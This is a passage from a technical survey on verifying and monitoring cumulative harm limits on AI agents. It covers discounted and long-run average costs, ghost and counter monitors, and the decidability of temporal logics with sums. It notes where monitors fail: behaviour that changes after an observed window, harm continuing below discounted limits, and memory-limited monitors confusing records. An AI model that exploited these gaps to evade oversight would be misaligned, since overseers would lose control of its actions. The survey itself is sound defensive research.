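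The result also fixes a common way of estimating the probability that $D$ exceeds a threshold. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin at the start to decide whether to change one setting at every step or never. With $\lambda = 0.99$, changing a setting at every step has a discounted cost of exactly 100. A verifier that checks longer and longer prefixes can never rule out that this cost exceeds 100, so it can only bound the probability between 0 and 0.5. Subtracting the probability that the cost is exactly 100, which is 0.5, from the upper bound gives the correct value of 0.

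The problem gets harder if the agent still has choices to make. Bertrand and colleagues can compute the highest probability of an exact hit over policies with finite memory. But in one of their examples, a policy with infinite memory succeeds with probability 1, while every finite-memory policy has probability 0. Computing the maximum over all policies is at least as hard as the original problem, which they still describe as open.

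This affects simple limits very little. To check $D \le B$ on a finite model, a verifier computes the worst value exactly by linear programming and compares it with $B$. Where sums exactly equal to $B$ cause problems, the verifier can treat any sum above $B - \varepsilon$ as a violation and accept a few false alarms.

### Repairing a discounted limit

The cheapest repair is to apply the limit from every reachable state instead of only from the start. The verifier already has a value $v(q)$ for each state, so it only needs to check that all of them are at most $B$. A harm of 1,000,000 at step 2,000 now breaks a limit of 50, since the sum that starts at that step counts the harm in full. Summing $c_t = D_t - \lambda D_{t+1}$ over any $n$ consecutive steps, with every $D_t$ between 0 and $B$, gives a total of at most

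$$(1-\lambda)B\,n + \lambda B.$$

With $\lambda = 0.999$ and $B = 50$, this is $0.05n + 49.95$, almost the same bound as for the capped allowance in the previous section. A monitor cannot observe future costs, but it can get the same bound by discounting past ones. It keeps one number, $E_t = c_t + \lambda E_{t-1}$, and blocks any action that would raise it above $B$. Even with this repair, harm can still continue forever at a rate of $(1-\lambda)B$ per step.

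Discounting is unnecessary if every trajectory is certain to end. On a finite model with non-negative costs and no opponent, the undiscounted total is bounded exactly when no reachable loop contains a step with positive cost, which a verifier can check in linear time. But omitting the discount on these grounds requires a proof of termination, which is impossible for a service meant to run indefinitely. The total must also carry over when the system restarts.

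Another option is to impose limits with several discount factors. Adding a limit with $\lambda = 0.9999$ to one with 0.99 raises the weight of the harm at step 2,000 from 0.002 to about 819,000, but the same harm still counts for less than 1 from step 138,149 onward. Checking a given policy takes one computation per factor, but finding a policy that meets several limits is harder. Bertrand and colleagues list the verification of MDPs against several discounted objectives among the problems at least as hard as the target problem. Letting the factor vary from step to step within one automaton is harder still, because comparing two such automata is in general undecidable.

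Finally, a designer can keep the discounted limit and add a cap $L$ on the undiscounted total cost from step $n$ onward. The model then needs a clock up to $n$ and a counter up to $L$, so it grows by a factor of about $n + L$, which is still manageable with $n = 917$ and $L = 10$. For irreversible changes, it makes sense to set $n = 0$, which makes the cap an ordinary budget. If $L \le B$ as well, the discounted limit is redundant, because the discounted cost never exceeds the undiscounted total.

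## Which cumulative properties a finite record can refute

A monitor that counts changes can detect a budget violation at the step where it happens, but no finite log can show a violation of a limit on the long-run average, however good the monitor is.

In 1977 Leslie Lamport introduced the terms safety and liveness for classes of yes/no properties, and in 1985 Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider defined them exactly. If a run violates a safety property, some finite prefix of the run proves it, whereas no finite prefix can prove that a liveness property is violated. Many properties are neither. One example is the rule that an agent changes at most 50 settings and eventually reports to its owner. An agent that never reports breaks the rule, but no finite prefix proves that it never will, so the rule is not a safety property. A 51st change proves a violation, so the rule is not a liveness property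 either. Alpern and Schneider proved that every yes/no property is, like this one, a safety property and a liveness property joined by "and".

A property can be split in more than one way, and some splits hide the refutable part. Suppose one rule limits the total to 50 changes unless the agent ends up only reading files forever, and another limits it to 50 unless the agent ends up only writing log entries forever. No finite record refutes either rule alone, because the agent could still settle into the exempt behaviour. But no trajectory can do both, so the two rules together are equivalent to a budget of 50 changes, which a finite record can refute. An auditor who checked each rule separately would wrongly conclude that a monitor is useless.

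### The ghost monitor

A numerical property gives each trajectory a number, such as its total cost. Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç (2023), in *Quantitative Safety and Liveness*, extended the classification to such properties using an imaginary device called a "ghost monitor", which watches a trajectory one observation at a time. After each observation, it holds the set of values that the property could still take over all possible continuations. It rejects the claim "the value is at most $v$" once all the remaining values lie above $v$ by some margin.

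A finite record can refute a limit $v$ on a cost if, whenever the value of a trajectory exceeds $v$, some finite prefix shows it. A finite record can confirm the limit if, whenever the value is below $v$, some finite prefix shows that. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) develops the theory further, starting from claims of the form "at least $v$", which suit rewards. Its terms are therefore reversed for costs, and the limits that a monitor can refute are called co-safe.

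A finite record can refute the claim that no request waits more than ten seconds, and it can confirm the claim that at least one request gets its answer within ten seconds. It can neither refute nor confirm the claim that the long-run average wait is at most ten seconds. That average can be infinite even when every request gets an answer, for example if the waits are 1, 2, 3 seconds and so on.

### Sorting the limits

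Suppose that the agent freely chooses a cost between 0 and $W$ at each step. Let $S_n$ be the total cost of the first $n$ steps and $D_n$ their discounted cost.

**Total cost at most $B$.** After $n$ steps, the total cost is at least $S_n$, the cost so far. If the whole trajectory costs more than $B$, some $S_n$ already exceeds $B$, and that prefix refutes the limit. No prefix confirms the limit while the agent can still cause costs.

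**Discounted cost at most $c$.** The final value lies between $D_n$ and $D_n + \lambda^n W/(1-\lambda)$, by the tail bound from the previous section. This interval shrinks to a point as $n$ grows, so a finite record can both refute and confirm the limit. Boker and colleagues proved a kind of converse. If finite records can refute and confirm every limit on a numerical property, then, as with a discounted sum, for any margin $\varepsilon$ there is a number of steps after which nothing the agent does can change the value by $\varepsilon$ or more.

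No finite record can refute the claim that the long-run average cost is at most $c$. From any point on, the agent can keep to a constant cost $x$ between 0 and $W$, which makes the average $x$ whatever happened before. Boker and colleagues show that no finite record determines the value of any prefix-independent property.

**The total stays finite.** This property requires the total cost to stay within some budget but doesn't specify the budget. After any prefix, the agent could stop causing costs, which keeps the total finite, or cause a cost of 1 at every later step, which makes it infinite. The ghost monitor can therefore never rule out either answer.

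| Limit | Values still possible after $n$ steps | Refutable? | Confirmable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total at most $B$ | $S_n$ or more | Yes | No |
| Discounted cost at most $c$ | $D_n$ to $D_n + \lambda^n W/(1-\lambda)$ | Yes | Yes |
| Long-run average at most $c$ | 0 to $W$ | No | No |
| Total stays finite | finite or infinite | No | No |
| At most $K$ in any $w$ consecutive steps | largest window so far, up to $wW$ | Yes | No |
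| Average over the first $N$ steps at most $c$ | $S_n/N$ to $(S_n + (N-n)W)/N$ | Yes | Yes |

The wording "at most" matters in these limits because a finite record can't always refute "less than". If an agent changes one setting at every step and $\lambda = 0.99$, its discounted cost is exactly 100, so the claim that the cost is less than 100 is false. But no prefix refutes the claim, because after $n$ steps the cost so far is $100(1 - 0.99^n)$, which is below 100, and the agent could make no further changes. Budgets have the same problem when costs can be fractions, since $1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + \dots$ reaches 1 only in the limit. The problem doesn't arise with whole-number costs, where "less than 51" means "at most 50".

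### The refutable part of a property

Boker and colleagues extended Alpern and Schneider's theorem to numerical properties. They proved that every such property is the smaller, on each trajectory, of a safety part and a liveness part. After each step, the ghost monitor gives the highest value still possible, and the safety part is the limit of these values. It is never below the true value, because the true value always remains possible. The liveness part equals the original property wherever the safety part is higher than the original, and equals the property's top value everywhere else, so the smaller of the two parts is always the original value.

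One example is an automaton for the power consumption of a device. Observations are *on* (power 2), *eco* (1), *off* (0) and *err* (an error, 0). After an error the power stays at 0 forever, whatever observations follow. The value of a trajectory is the highest power level that keeps recurring. The safety part is 2 until an error and 0 afterwards, and the liveness part ignores errors.

| Trajectory | Value | Safety part | Liveness part |
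|---|---|---|---|
| *off* forever | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| *eco* and *off* in turn, forever | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| *on* forever, except for one *err* at step 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A monitor can report a result only for the third trajectory, where at step 1,000 it can reject the claim that the device will keep returning to full power.

For a limit on cost, the more useful case is one where an error leaves the device stuck at full power. The lowest long-run level still possible is then 0 before an error and 2 after it, so an error refutes the claim that the long-run level is at most 1. The same reasoning applies to averages. The table of limits assumed that the agent can always change its behaviour. If a model contains states that the system cannot leave, a record that shows the system entering one can refute a limit on the long-run average.

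A specification can also deliberately combine a refutable part with one that no finite record can refute. For example, its value could be the long-run average cost if the agent deletes at most $B$ files, and infinity otherwise. A monitor can enforce the refutable part, which is 0 until the agent deletes more than $B$ files and infinity afterward. The long-run average needs another method.

### Deciding the class automatically

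If a property is given as an automaton with finitely many states, an algorithm can decide whether it is safe or live. The algorithm first computes the highest value achievable from each state, using Karp's method for averages. It then labels every transition into a state with that state's highest value, which produces an automaton for the safety part in polynomial time. The property is safe if the new automaton always gives the same value as the original, and live if the new automaton always gives the top value.

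The comparison takes the most computation. For automata with several possible runs on the same trajectory, the liveness check is PSPACE-complete, so known algorithms can take exponential time. The safety check is also PSPACE-complete for recurring peaks, as in the power example. It is harder for long-run averages, because no algorithm can decide in general whether two such automata agree. Boker and colleagues avoid this problem by using the fact that the weights of the safety part eventually stop changing along any run. They make that automaton deterministic, subtract its weights from the original's and test whether the difference is always zero, which takes at most exponential memory. For deterministic automata, both checks take only polynomial time, and automata for discounted sums are always safe. The results also apply to upper limits on cost if one multiplies all weights by −1, provided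 that the automaton gives each trajectory the lowest value of its runs.

The Quantitative Automata Kit (QuAK) implements these checks. In *QuAK*, Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2024) tested its central subroutine on 1,000 random automata for averages, each with up to 100 states. Many runs hit the 100-second limit, and most of the others finished quickly. QuAK does not yet handle discounted sums. *Automating the Analysis of Quantitative Automata with QuAK* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that also prints a trajectory to explain its answer. In the paper's example, a device that stays in low-power mode forever averages 2, although an average of 4 remains possible after any number of steps. The claim that the average is at least 3 is therefore false, but no finite record refutes it.

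An ordinary automaton picks its weights from a fixed finite list, so it can't add up the penalties for a task that may run for any length of time. *Extending QuAK with Nested Quantitative Automata* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and colleagues, 2026) adds automata that start a helper for each task. The helper sums the penalties until the task ends, and the parent averages the sums. The tool can then decide whether any trajectory has a long-run average penalty per task of at least $v$, if the average is defined as the upper limit, which is the cautious choice for penalties. Whether this can be decided for the lower limit is an open question.

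### Blocking, proving and estimating

If a limit is refutable, a gate can act before the violation. It computes the lowest value that would still be possible after a proposed action and blocks the action if that value is above the limit. For a budget, this is the earlier check $c \le r$. If an opponent controls some of the steps, a harmless continuation must be one the agent can force, and the minimum credits in energy games measure this.

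No gate can enforce a limit on the long-run average in this way, because every long-run average is still possible after any action. The owner can instead prove that the limit holds in a model, for example with the potentials that certify a policy in a mean-payoff game. Proving a refutable limit requires an invariant, such as $k \le 50$ for the gate, while proving that a total stays finite usually takes a ranking function. This is a whole number that never rises, falls at every step that adds to the total and cannot go below zero. If each setting can change only once, the number of settings not yet changed is a ranking function.

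The other route is to make a statistical assumption. Suppose an agent made 300 changes in 10,000 steps, and the limit is 0.05 changes per step. If steps are independent and all have the same chance of a change, Hoeffding's inequality shows that an agent with a true rate of 0.05 or more would make 300 or fewer changes with probability at most $e^{-8}$, about 0.0003. But an agent that behaves differently after step 10,000 breaks the assumption, and the record can't be used to detect that in advance.

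Running averages are still useful for describing what has happened so far. Chalupa and colleagues used QuAK to monitor a simulated drone, scoring it by the average change between successive acceleration commands. In one setting, smoothing an erratic flight path cut the score from 12.83 to 0.15 and energy use from 9.95 to 3.40. Whatever the score for a finished flight, the long-run average could still take any value if the drone flew on.

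### What a deadline costs

Adding a deadline makes an unrefutable requirement refutable. For example, "the agent eventually restores the configuration" becomes "the agent restores it within 1,000 steps", which a record of the first 1,000 steps is enough to check. However, an agent that finishes at step 1,001 fails the new requirement, although it met the original one.

A deadline on an average can be too weak as well as too strict. Suppose the average over the first 10,000 steps may be at most 0.05, which allows 500 changes. A monitor can refute the property as soon as it sees the 501st change in those steps. But an agent that makes 500 changes in the first 10,000 steps and then one at every later step satisfies the property, even though its long-run average is 1.

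A finite record can refute the sliding-window limit described earlier, which allows at most 50 changes in any 1,000 consecutive steps. This limit also rejects an agent that makes 51 changes at the start and none afterwards, although that agent's long-run average is 0. A budget is the refutable substitute for the claim that the total stays finite, but every budget $B$ rejects some trajectory with a finite total, such as one whose total is $B + 1$. So someone has to pick the number that the original requirement left open, and that number determines how much harm is allowed.

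### Monitors with a few counters

Unlike the ghost monitor, real monitors have limited memory. *Monitoring Event Frequencies* (2019) defines a counter monitor as one with finitely many control states and a fixed set of whole-number registers. At each observation it tests the registers, updates them and produces an output. Register monitors generalise counter monitors by allowing other arithmetic, such as adding one register to another. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) uses register monitors that output an interval of real numbers, which is a natural format for an estimate.

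One counter, holding the number of backups minus deletions, is enough to check the earlier rule that an agent must never have deleted more files than it has backed up. Applying the same rule separately to two types of file requires more than one counter, even though every violation is visible in a finite record.

Suppose the monitor has 100 control states and one counter that starts at 0 and changes by at most 1 per step. Within 199 steps it can reach at most $100 \times 200 = 20{,}000$ configurations. But up to 199 backups can be divided between the two types in $200 \times 201/2 = 20{,}100$ ways, so two different divisions must leave the monitor in the same configuration. These divisions differ in the number of backups of at least one type, say 3 in one and 5 in the other. If the agent then deletes 5 files of that type, it breaks the rule in the first case and obeys it in the second, but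 the monitor gives the same answer in both. Adding control states only delays this failure to longer records. Ferrère, Henzinger and Saraç, who introduced register monitors in 2018, proved in general that an extra counter lets a monitor check more properties.

A monitor can save memory by accepting approximate answers. Henzinger and colleagues showed in *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* that finitely many states are enough to approximate discounted sums, and other properties that are both refutable and confirmable, to any desired precision. Their construction uses a separate state for each record up to a certain length. With costs of 0 or 1, $\lambda = 0.99$ and a precision of 0.01, that length is the 917 steps found earlier, and there are about $10^{276}$ such records. Two registers can replace these states, one for the sum so far and one for the current weight $\lambda^t$, each rounded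 to enough digits. Adding registers does not help with the long-run average, because even the ghost monitor cannot narrow it down.

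## Temporal logics with sums and averages

The earlier sections gave each limit its own definition and algorithm. But a rule often ties a total to events. For example, an agent may be allowed to spend more once a person approves, or it must always keep enough of its allowed changes to restore the network. Writing such rules requires a temporal logic whose formulas can include sums and averages.

Boker, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal specifications with accumulative values*, worked out how far such logics can go before model checking becomes impossible. One of their examples is a system with a variable $p$, which is 1 when an output is correct and 0 when it is wrong, and a variable $v$ for the energy gained or used at each step:

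$$\mathbf{AG}\,(\mathrm{Avg}(p) \ge 0.95 \ \wedge\ \mathrm{Sum}(v) \ge 0).$$

$\mathrm{Sum}(v)$ is the total of $v$ from the start up to the current step, and $\mathrm{Avg}(v)$ is that total divided by the number of steps. $\mathbf{A}$ means "on every trajectory" and $\mathbf{G}$ means "always". The formula therefore requires that, at every moment, at least 95% of the outputs so far are correct and the energy has not run out.

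The half about energy is the energy objective from earlier. Subtracting 0.95 from $p$ at every step turns the half about accuracy into an energy objective too. Each correct output then adds 0.05 and each wrong one subtracts 0.95, so at least 19 correct outputs must come before the first error. After a million correct outputs, the system may produce 52,631 wrong ones in a row and still meet the objective.

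The logic can also compare two totals. Let $b$ be 1 at each backup and $d$ be 1 at each deletion. The rule that an agent must never have deleted more files than it has backed up, which no formula of ordinary temporal logic can express, becomes $\mathbf{AG}\,(\mathrm{Sum}(b) \ge \mathrm{Sum}(d))$. With $\mathbf{E}$ for "on some trajectory", formulas can also be about what the agent could still do:

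$$\mathbf{AG}\,\mathbf{EF}\,(\mathit{restored} \wedge \mathrm{Sum}(c) \le 50).$$

This means that from every point the agent can reach, some continuation brings back the original configuration within a total of 50 changes.

### The run so far and the whole run

$\mathrm{Sum}$ and $\mathrm{Avg}$ cover the steps up to the current one, so their values change along the trajectory. The 2014 paper also studies assertions about the whole infinite run, such as $\mathrm{LimSupAvg}(c) \le \nu$, where $\mathrm{LimSupAvg}$ is the limit superior of the running average.

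An agent that changes one setting at the first step and none afterwards violates $\mathbf{AG}\,(\mathrm{Avg}(c) \le 0.05)$ immediately, because its average after that step is 1. But it satisfies $\mathrm{LimSupAvg}(c) \le 0.05$, because long-run averages are prefix-independent. For the same reason, putting "always" or "eventually" in front of a whole-run assertion does not change whether it holds.

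Assertions about the run so far are harder to verify. An ordinary model checker for branching-time logic decides once for each state whether a formula holds there. With $\mathrm{Sum}$, a formula can hold on one visit to a state and fail on the next, because the total depends on the path taken to reach the state, and the number of possible totals is unbounded.

### Counting edges

Boker and colleagues proved that formulas about running totals remain decidable when they are built from "and", "not", $\mathbf{EF}$ ("it is possible to reach"), $\mathbf{EX}$ ("some next step leads to"), and their opposites $\mathbf{AG}$ and $\mathbf{AX}$. All the formulas above that use only $\mathrm{Sum}$ and $\mathrm{Avg}$ belong to this fragment.

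The proof uses the fact that a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. In the earlier upgrade example, let $x$ be the number of routine steps (cost 1), $y$ the number of upgrades from A to B (cost 4) and $z$ the number of free steps back to A. If a trajectory starts in A and ends in B, then $y = z + 1$, and its total cost is $x + 4y$. Whether the agent can be in B with a total of exactly 50 is then a question about whole numbers:

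$$\exists\, x, y, z \ge 0:\quad y = z + 1 \ \wedge\ x + 4y = 50.$$

The answer is yes, for example with $x = 46$, $y = 1$ and $z = 0$. In larger models the counts must also describe one connected path, and a formula whose length is proportional to the number of edges can express this.

Statements of this kind belong to Presburger arithmetic, which has whole numbers, addition, comparison and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists", but no multiplication of one variable by another. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that an algorithm can decide whether any such statement is true. In a nested formula, each $\mathbf{EF}$ introduces its own set of counts, and the inner total includes the outer counts as well. The restoration formula becomes "for all counts of a path from the start to some state, there exist counts of a path from there to the original configuration such that the total over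 both paths is at most 50".

The worst-case running time is triply exponential. A much faster method is unlikely, because Boker and colleagues also translate every Presburger statement back into a model-checking problem of about the same size. The high running time comes from nesting temporal operators. A single $\mathbf{AG}$ or $\mathbf{EF}$ over plain totals needs only one block of counts, and deciding whether suitable counts exist is in NP.

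The fragment can also handle averages per event. For example, a formula can limit the average wait for an approval to 10 steps by giving each step of waiting a weight of 1 and each new request a weight of −10, and requiring that the sum never exceed 0. However, no model-checking algorithm exists for a logic that can compare two such averages, such as two agents' damage per task, as freely as it compares totals. Such a logic can express $\mathrm{Sum}(z)/\mathrm{Sum}(x) = \mathrm{Sum}(y)$, which is the multiplication $z = x \cdot y$, and arithmetic with both addition and multiplication is undecidable.

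### A formula that checks every branch

Model checking becomes undecidable for the two main temporal logics, LTL (linear temporal logic, which describes single trajectories) and CTL (computation tree logic, which combines $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{E}$ with all the usual operators), once they include the assertion $\mathrm{Sum}(v) \ge 0$ or $\mathrm{Avg}(v) \ge 0$. The proof encodes the halting problem for two-counter machines as a model-checking problem. A two-counter machine is a program that can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it, or jump to another line depending on whether a counter is zero. These machines can simulate any computer, so no algorithm can decide in general whether a given one halts.

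Boker and colleagues build a model with one state for each line of the program. A variable $u$ is 1 where the program adds to counter $x$ and −1 where it subtracts, so $\mathrm{Sum}(u)$ always equals $x$, and a variable $v$ does the same for counter $y$. The model has no way to test for zero, because its steps cannot depend on the totals. At a line that tests $x$, it therefore branches freely to a state labelled $\mathit{zero}_x$ or to one labelled $\mathit{positive}_x$, whether or not the label is true. The formula supplies the missing test:

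$$\mathbf{EG}\,\big[(\mathit{zero}_x \to \mathrm{Sum}(u) = 0) \wedge (\mathit{positive}_x \to \mathrm{Sum}(u) \ne 0) \wedge \dots \wedge \neg\mathit{halt}\big],$$

where the dots stand for the same two conditions on $y$. $\mathbf{EG}$ means that some trajectory satisfies the condition at every step.

Suppose the program moves the contents of $x$ into $y$ one unit at a time, starting with $x = 2$. A trajectory that goes straight to $\mathit{zero}_x$ violates the formula there, because $\mathrm{Sum}(u)$ is 2. Only the program's actual run takes the correct branch every time. The formula therefore holds exactly when the program never halts, so an algorithm that could check all such formulas would solve the halting problem.

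$\mathbf{EF}$ cannot replace $\mathbf{EG}$ in this argument because it constrains only the end of a trajectory, and a trajectory that took a wrong branch early can still end with totals that look right. LTL has the same problem as $\mathbf{EG}$ because it can follow a single trajectory step by step. The dual of $\mathbf{EG}$, $\mathbf{AF}$ ("on every trajectory, eventually"), also has this problem, and it is needed to require that backups always catch up with deletions in the end.

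Averages of yes/no observations are enough for undecidability, even without numeric variables. If we write a counter change of −1 as the two steps "no, no", 0 as "yes, no" and 1 as "yes, yes", the counter is zero exactly when half of the recorded steps are "yes".

### Majorities and frequencies

The proof above needs $\mathbf{EG}$ or "until", but *"Most of" leads to undecidability* (Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn, 2020) shows that much less is enough for undecidability. Its logic describes finite trajectories and has only "eventually" (and with it "always") plus an operator for "at least half of the earlier steps satisfied this". If at least half of the earlier steps satisfied a condition and at least half did not, then exactly half did, which again gives a test for equality.

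The logic has no "next" operator, so the formula needs another way to make one step follow from the previous one. It requires a step to be white when exactly half of the earlier steps were white, and a shadow otherwise. An exact half is possible only after an even number of steps, so white steps and shadows alternate, starting with white at step 0. Each shadow can then copy information from the white step before it.

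This does not contradict the result for $\mathbf{EF}$, because "always" and "eventually" refer to the same trajectory in a linear logic, whereas each $\mathbf{EF}$ can refer to a new one. Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn also found a decidable version of full LTL with percentages that restricts the use of negation.

Frequency LTL, proposed in 2012, relaxes the "until" operator. The formula $\varphi\ \mathbf{U}^{r}\ \psi$ requires that $\psi$ eventually holds and that $\varphi$ holds on at least a fraction $r$ of the steps before it. The original proof that this logic is undecidable contained an error, but the result is true. Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn gave a valid proof of undecidability for their weaker logic.

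The branching-time version is decidable, however. *Model-checking Counting Temporal Logics on Flat Structures* (Decker, Habermehl and colleagues, 2017) gives an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of the model and at most exponential in the length of the formula. To check that $\varphi$ holds in at least a fraction $r = n/m$ of the steps, a counter loses $n$ at every step and gains $m$ at every step where $\varphi$ holds, and the final balance must not be negative. One counter at a time suffices because each "until" starts its count from zero, so whether it holds depends only on the current state. This is a drawback for limiting harm, because the count ignores whatever the agent did before it began, as happens when a budget resets between sessions.

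### Long-run averages are easier

Boker and colleagues proved that LTL stays decidable if its assertions are about long-run averages instead of running averages. Each long-run assertion is either true or false for a whole trajectory, so a verifier looking for a trajectory that breaks a rule with $m$ such assertions can try all $2^m$ combinations of truth values. Substituting a combination into the formula leaves an ordinary LTL formula and a list of conditions on averages.

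The verifier then combines the model with an automaton for the LTL formula and looks for a region in which every state can reach every other. The region must contain a state that the automaton needs to visit infinitely often, and it must allow a trajectory with the required averages. This is enough even if the trajectory never visits that state. Adding detours to the state at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on leaves the averages unchanged, because the detours take up a vanishing share of the time. Model checking takes polynomial time in the size of the model and exponential time in the length of the formula, which is no worse in general than for plain LTL.

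These detours are the ever rarer visits described earlier, so the logic still accepts an agent whose reports become rarer without end.

*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees*, from August 2026, extends this combination to several agents. Formulas in alternating-time logic can express that a group of agents can enforce a goal whatever the other agents do. The new logic adds limits on averages, which the same joint strategy must guarantee. Its weights are payoffs, which can be positive or negative, so an upper limit on a cost can be written as a lower limit on the negated cost.

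In the paper's example, two robots together carry pallets from a left and a right loading bay. Each delivery earns 4 for the bay the pallet came from. Other traffic can block the aisle, which costs each bay 1 and delays the delivery by a step. If the robots alternate between the bays and the aisle is blocked whenever possible, two deliveries take six steps and each bay earns $4 - 2 = 2$, an average of 1/3 per step. No strategy can guarantee both bays a higher average.

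Suppose instead that the left bay has to average 1 and both bays have to receive service forever. Serving only the left bay earns it 3 in every three steps, which meets the average but leaves the right bay unserved. As with the agent's reports, meeting both requirements exactly takes unlimited memory, but with finite memory the robots can come as close as they like. Each visit to the right bay leaves the left bay 4 short, so a left average of 0.99 allows one visit in every 134 deliveries, and the robots have to count to 134. In general, the memory needed grows in proportion to the denominator of the required average.

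Model checking with one average is 2EXPTIME-complete, the same as for the logic without payoffs, so it takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. With several averages, the complexity is the same if strategies have finite memory. If they have unlimited memory, it is not known whether the problem is decidable.

### Ways back to decidability

The counter-machine proof of undecidability depends on totals that can rise and fall without limit along a trajectory. Each restriction that restores decidability rules out some part of this behavior.

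Suppose each step adds a non-negative whole number to a total, and formulas compare totals only with fixed limits, the largest of which is $B$. A counter that stops at $B + 1$ is then enough, as in the first section, so model checking is decidable for any LTL or CTL formula about such budgets. For two extensions of the logic in *Counting CTL* (2012), model checking is PSPACE-complete without subtraction and undecidable with it. Averages need subtraction, because comparing an average with a threshold means subtracting the threshold from the running total at every step. Tracking an energy level that can rise again also needs subtraction, but the problem stays decidable if the battery has a maximum charge, because the number of levels is then finite.

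**Bounded windows.** *Weight Monitoring with Linear Temporal Logic* (Baier, Klein et al., 2014) extends LTL with sums over stretches of a trajectory. One of its formulas requires that a component with more than five errors in the last ten rounds receive no load until it has been replaced. If every stretch has a maximum length, the verifier can store the sums of all unfinished stretches in the state. The model then grows exponentially with that length, but model checking is still PSPACE-complete for models without probabilities and 2EXPTIME-complete for MDPs, as for plain LTL. The growth is hard to avoid, since even deciding whether the weights of the next $\ell$ steps can sum to exactly a given amount is NP-complete. If the stretches may run until some event occurs, the logic is undecidable even without any temporal operators besides the sums.

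**Flat models.** A model is flat if every state lies on at most one simple loop. A trajectory then goes round one loop some number of times, moves on to the next and never returns, so the number of rounds on each loop describes it completely. Decker and colleagues proved that even their most general counting logic is decidable on flat models. The upgrade model isn't flat, because state A lies on two loops, and realistic models of agents aren't flat either. But a verifier can search the flat parts of a larger model for violations. A flat part such as "routine work any number of times, then one upgrade" covers infinitely many trajectories, so searching it can reveal a violation that takes a million steps to develop. Finding no violation in the flat parts doesn't rule out one elsewhere in the model.

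Boker and colleagues asked whether model checking becomes decidable when formulas are restricted to a single numeric variable. In *Quantitative verification of weighted Kripke structures*, Bouyer, Gardy and Markey (2014) showed that it is decidable if the formulas constrain only the total, and undecidable if they constrain only the average. The difference makes sense because an average depends on both the total and the number of steps. Comparing it with 0.05 and with 0.1 tests two different combinations of these numbers, which is close to having two counters. The other question from 2014, about logics with operators for "on some trajectory, eventually always" and "on some trajectory, again and again", appears to be still open.

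*A Linear Temporal Logic of Frequencies on Finite Series of Events* (Antonelli, Buda and colleagues, 2026) covers series whose length is fixed in advance. Its operators compare the frequency so far with a target and determine whether the series can still meet that target by its end. In the paper's example, an image generator produces six pictures of engineers, of which three must show men and three women. If the first three show men, the series can still meet the target, but a fourth man makes that impossible. The logic also covers probabilities. If each picture independently shows a man with probability 0.75, the chance of success after three men is only 1/64, so a monitor can raise an alarm while correction is still possible. The same operators could also express a limit on the share of harmful actions in a batch of known size.

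### Comparing two specifications

For specifications written as weighted automata, checking whether a revised version is at least as strict as the old one on every trajectory is called the inclusion problem. Min-plus automata, the basic case, add up the weights along each possible run on a finite trajectory and take the lowest sum. Almagor, Arbel and Sheinvald (2025), in *Determinization of Min-Plus Weighted Automata is Decidable*, recall that no algorithm can decide in general whether two nondeterministic min-plus automata assign the same value to every trajectory. Inclusion is therefore undecidable too, since checking it in both directions would settle whether the automata agree. Agreement is also undecidable for long-run averages, so inclusion is undecidable there by the same argument. For deterministic min-plus automata, agreement is decidable.

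Some nondeterministic automata have no deterministic equivalent. Suppose the value of a log is the number of outages or the number of complaints, whichever is smaller. After $n$ outages and no complaints the value is 0, but if $n + 1$ complaints follow, it is $n$. A deterministic automaton would have to remember the difference between the two counts, which has no limit, so none exists. In general, a deterministic equivalent exists exactly when there is a bound on how far a run's value can rise above the lowest one and still become the lowest later.

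The 2025 paper showed that an algorithm can always recognise this, which had been an open question since the 1990s. The algorithm runs two searches side by side, one for a deterministic equivalent and one for evidence that no bound exists. One must succeed, but the proof gives no limit on how long that takes. *A Complexity Bound for Determinisation of Min-Plus Weighted Automata* (Almagor, Arbel and Sheinvald, 2026) then showed how to compute a limit on the bound itself, so a single check is enough. This limit is primitive recursive, but it can still be far too large for practical use.

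| Logic | Quantity | Model checking |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas with $\mathbf{EF}$, $\mathbf{EX}$, $\mathbf{AG}$, $\mathbf{AX}$ only | sums and averages so far | decidable, triply exponential at worst |
| LTL or CTL | sums or averages so far | undecidable |
| LTL or CTL | non-negative costs against fixed limits | decidable with capped counters |
| LTL | long-run averages | decidable, PSPACE-complete |
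| LTL with "eventually" only | majority of earlier steps | undecidable |
| Frequency CTL | share of steps before an event | decidable in exponential time |
| Frequency LTL | share of steps before an event | undecidable, but decidable on flat models |
| LTL | sums over windows of bounded length | decidable, PSPACE-complete without probabilities |
| Alternating-time logic, one average | long-run average | decidable, 2EXPTIME-complete |
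| Alternating-time logic, several averages | long-run averages | the same with finite memory, open with unlimited memory |

### What an undecidable logic still allows

Testing and run-time monitoring with these formulas still work despite undecidability, because computing $\mathrm{Sum}$ and $\mathrm{Avg}$ along a recorded trajectory takes one addition per step.

A verifier can also check all trajectories of up to $n$ steps, since a finite model has only finitely many of them, and then increase $n$. If a violation shows up in some finite prefix, this search will eventually find it. Otherwise the search never ends, and at any point it has only ruled out violations within the first $n$ steps.

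A guarantee with no time horizon needs a proof about the particular system. Suppose an agent repeatedly makes a backup, deletes one old file, and reports. The requirement that the numbers of backups and deletions are equal infinitely often, $\mathbf{GF}\,(\mathrm{Sum}(b) = \mathrm{Sum}(d))$, belongs to an undecidable logic, but the proof for this agent is short. Backups exceed deletions by 1 after each backup, and the deletion that immediately follows makes the counts equal again. They stay equal after the report.

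For more complicated systems, AI can look for a proof and a proof checker can confirm it, as Moon and Varshney did with language models and Dafny. Checking a finished proof is a routine computation that undecidability doesn't affect, but undecidability does guarantee that some searches for a proof will fail. If a sound proof system could prove every true statement of this kind and refute every false one, one could decide them all by going through its proofs one after another. So for any sound proof system, some agents obey their specification but the system can't prove that they do. The owner can avoid most of these cases by choosing a policy with a simple structure, like the fixed cycle of backup, deletion and report, over one whose behaviour depends on its totals in complicated ways.

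## Integrals and durations in logics for physical systems

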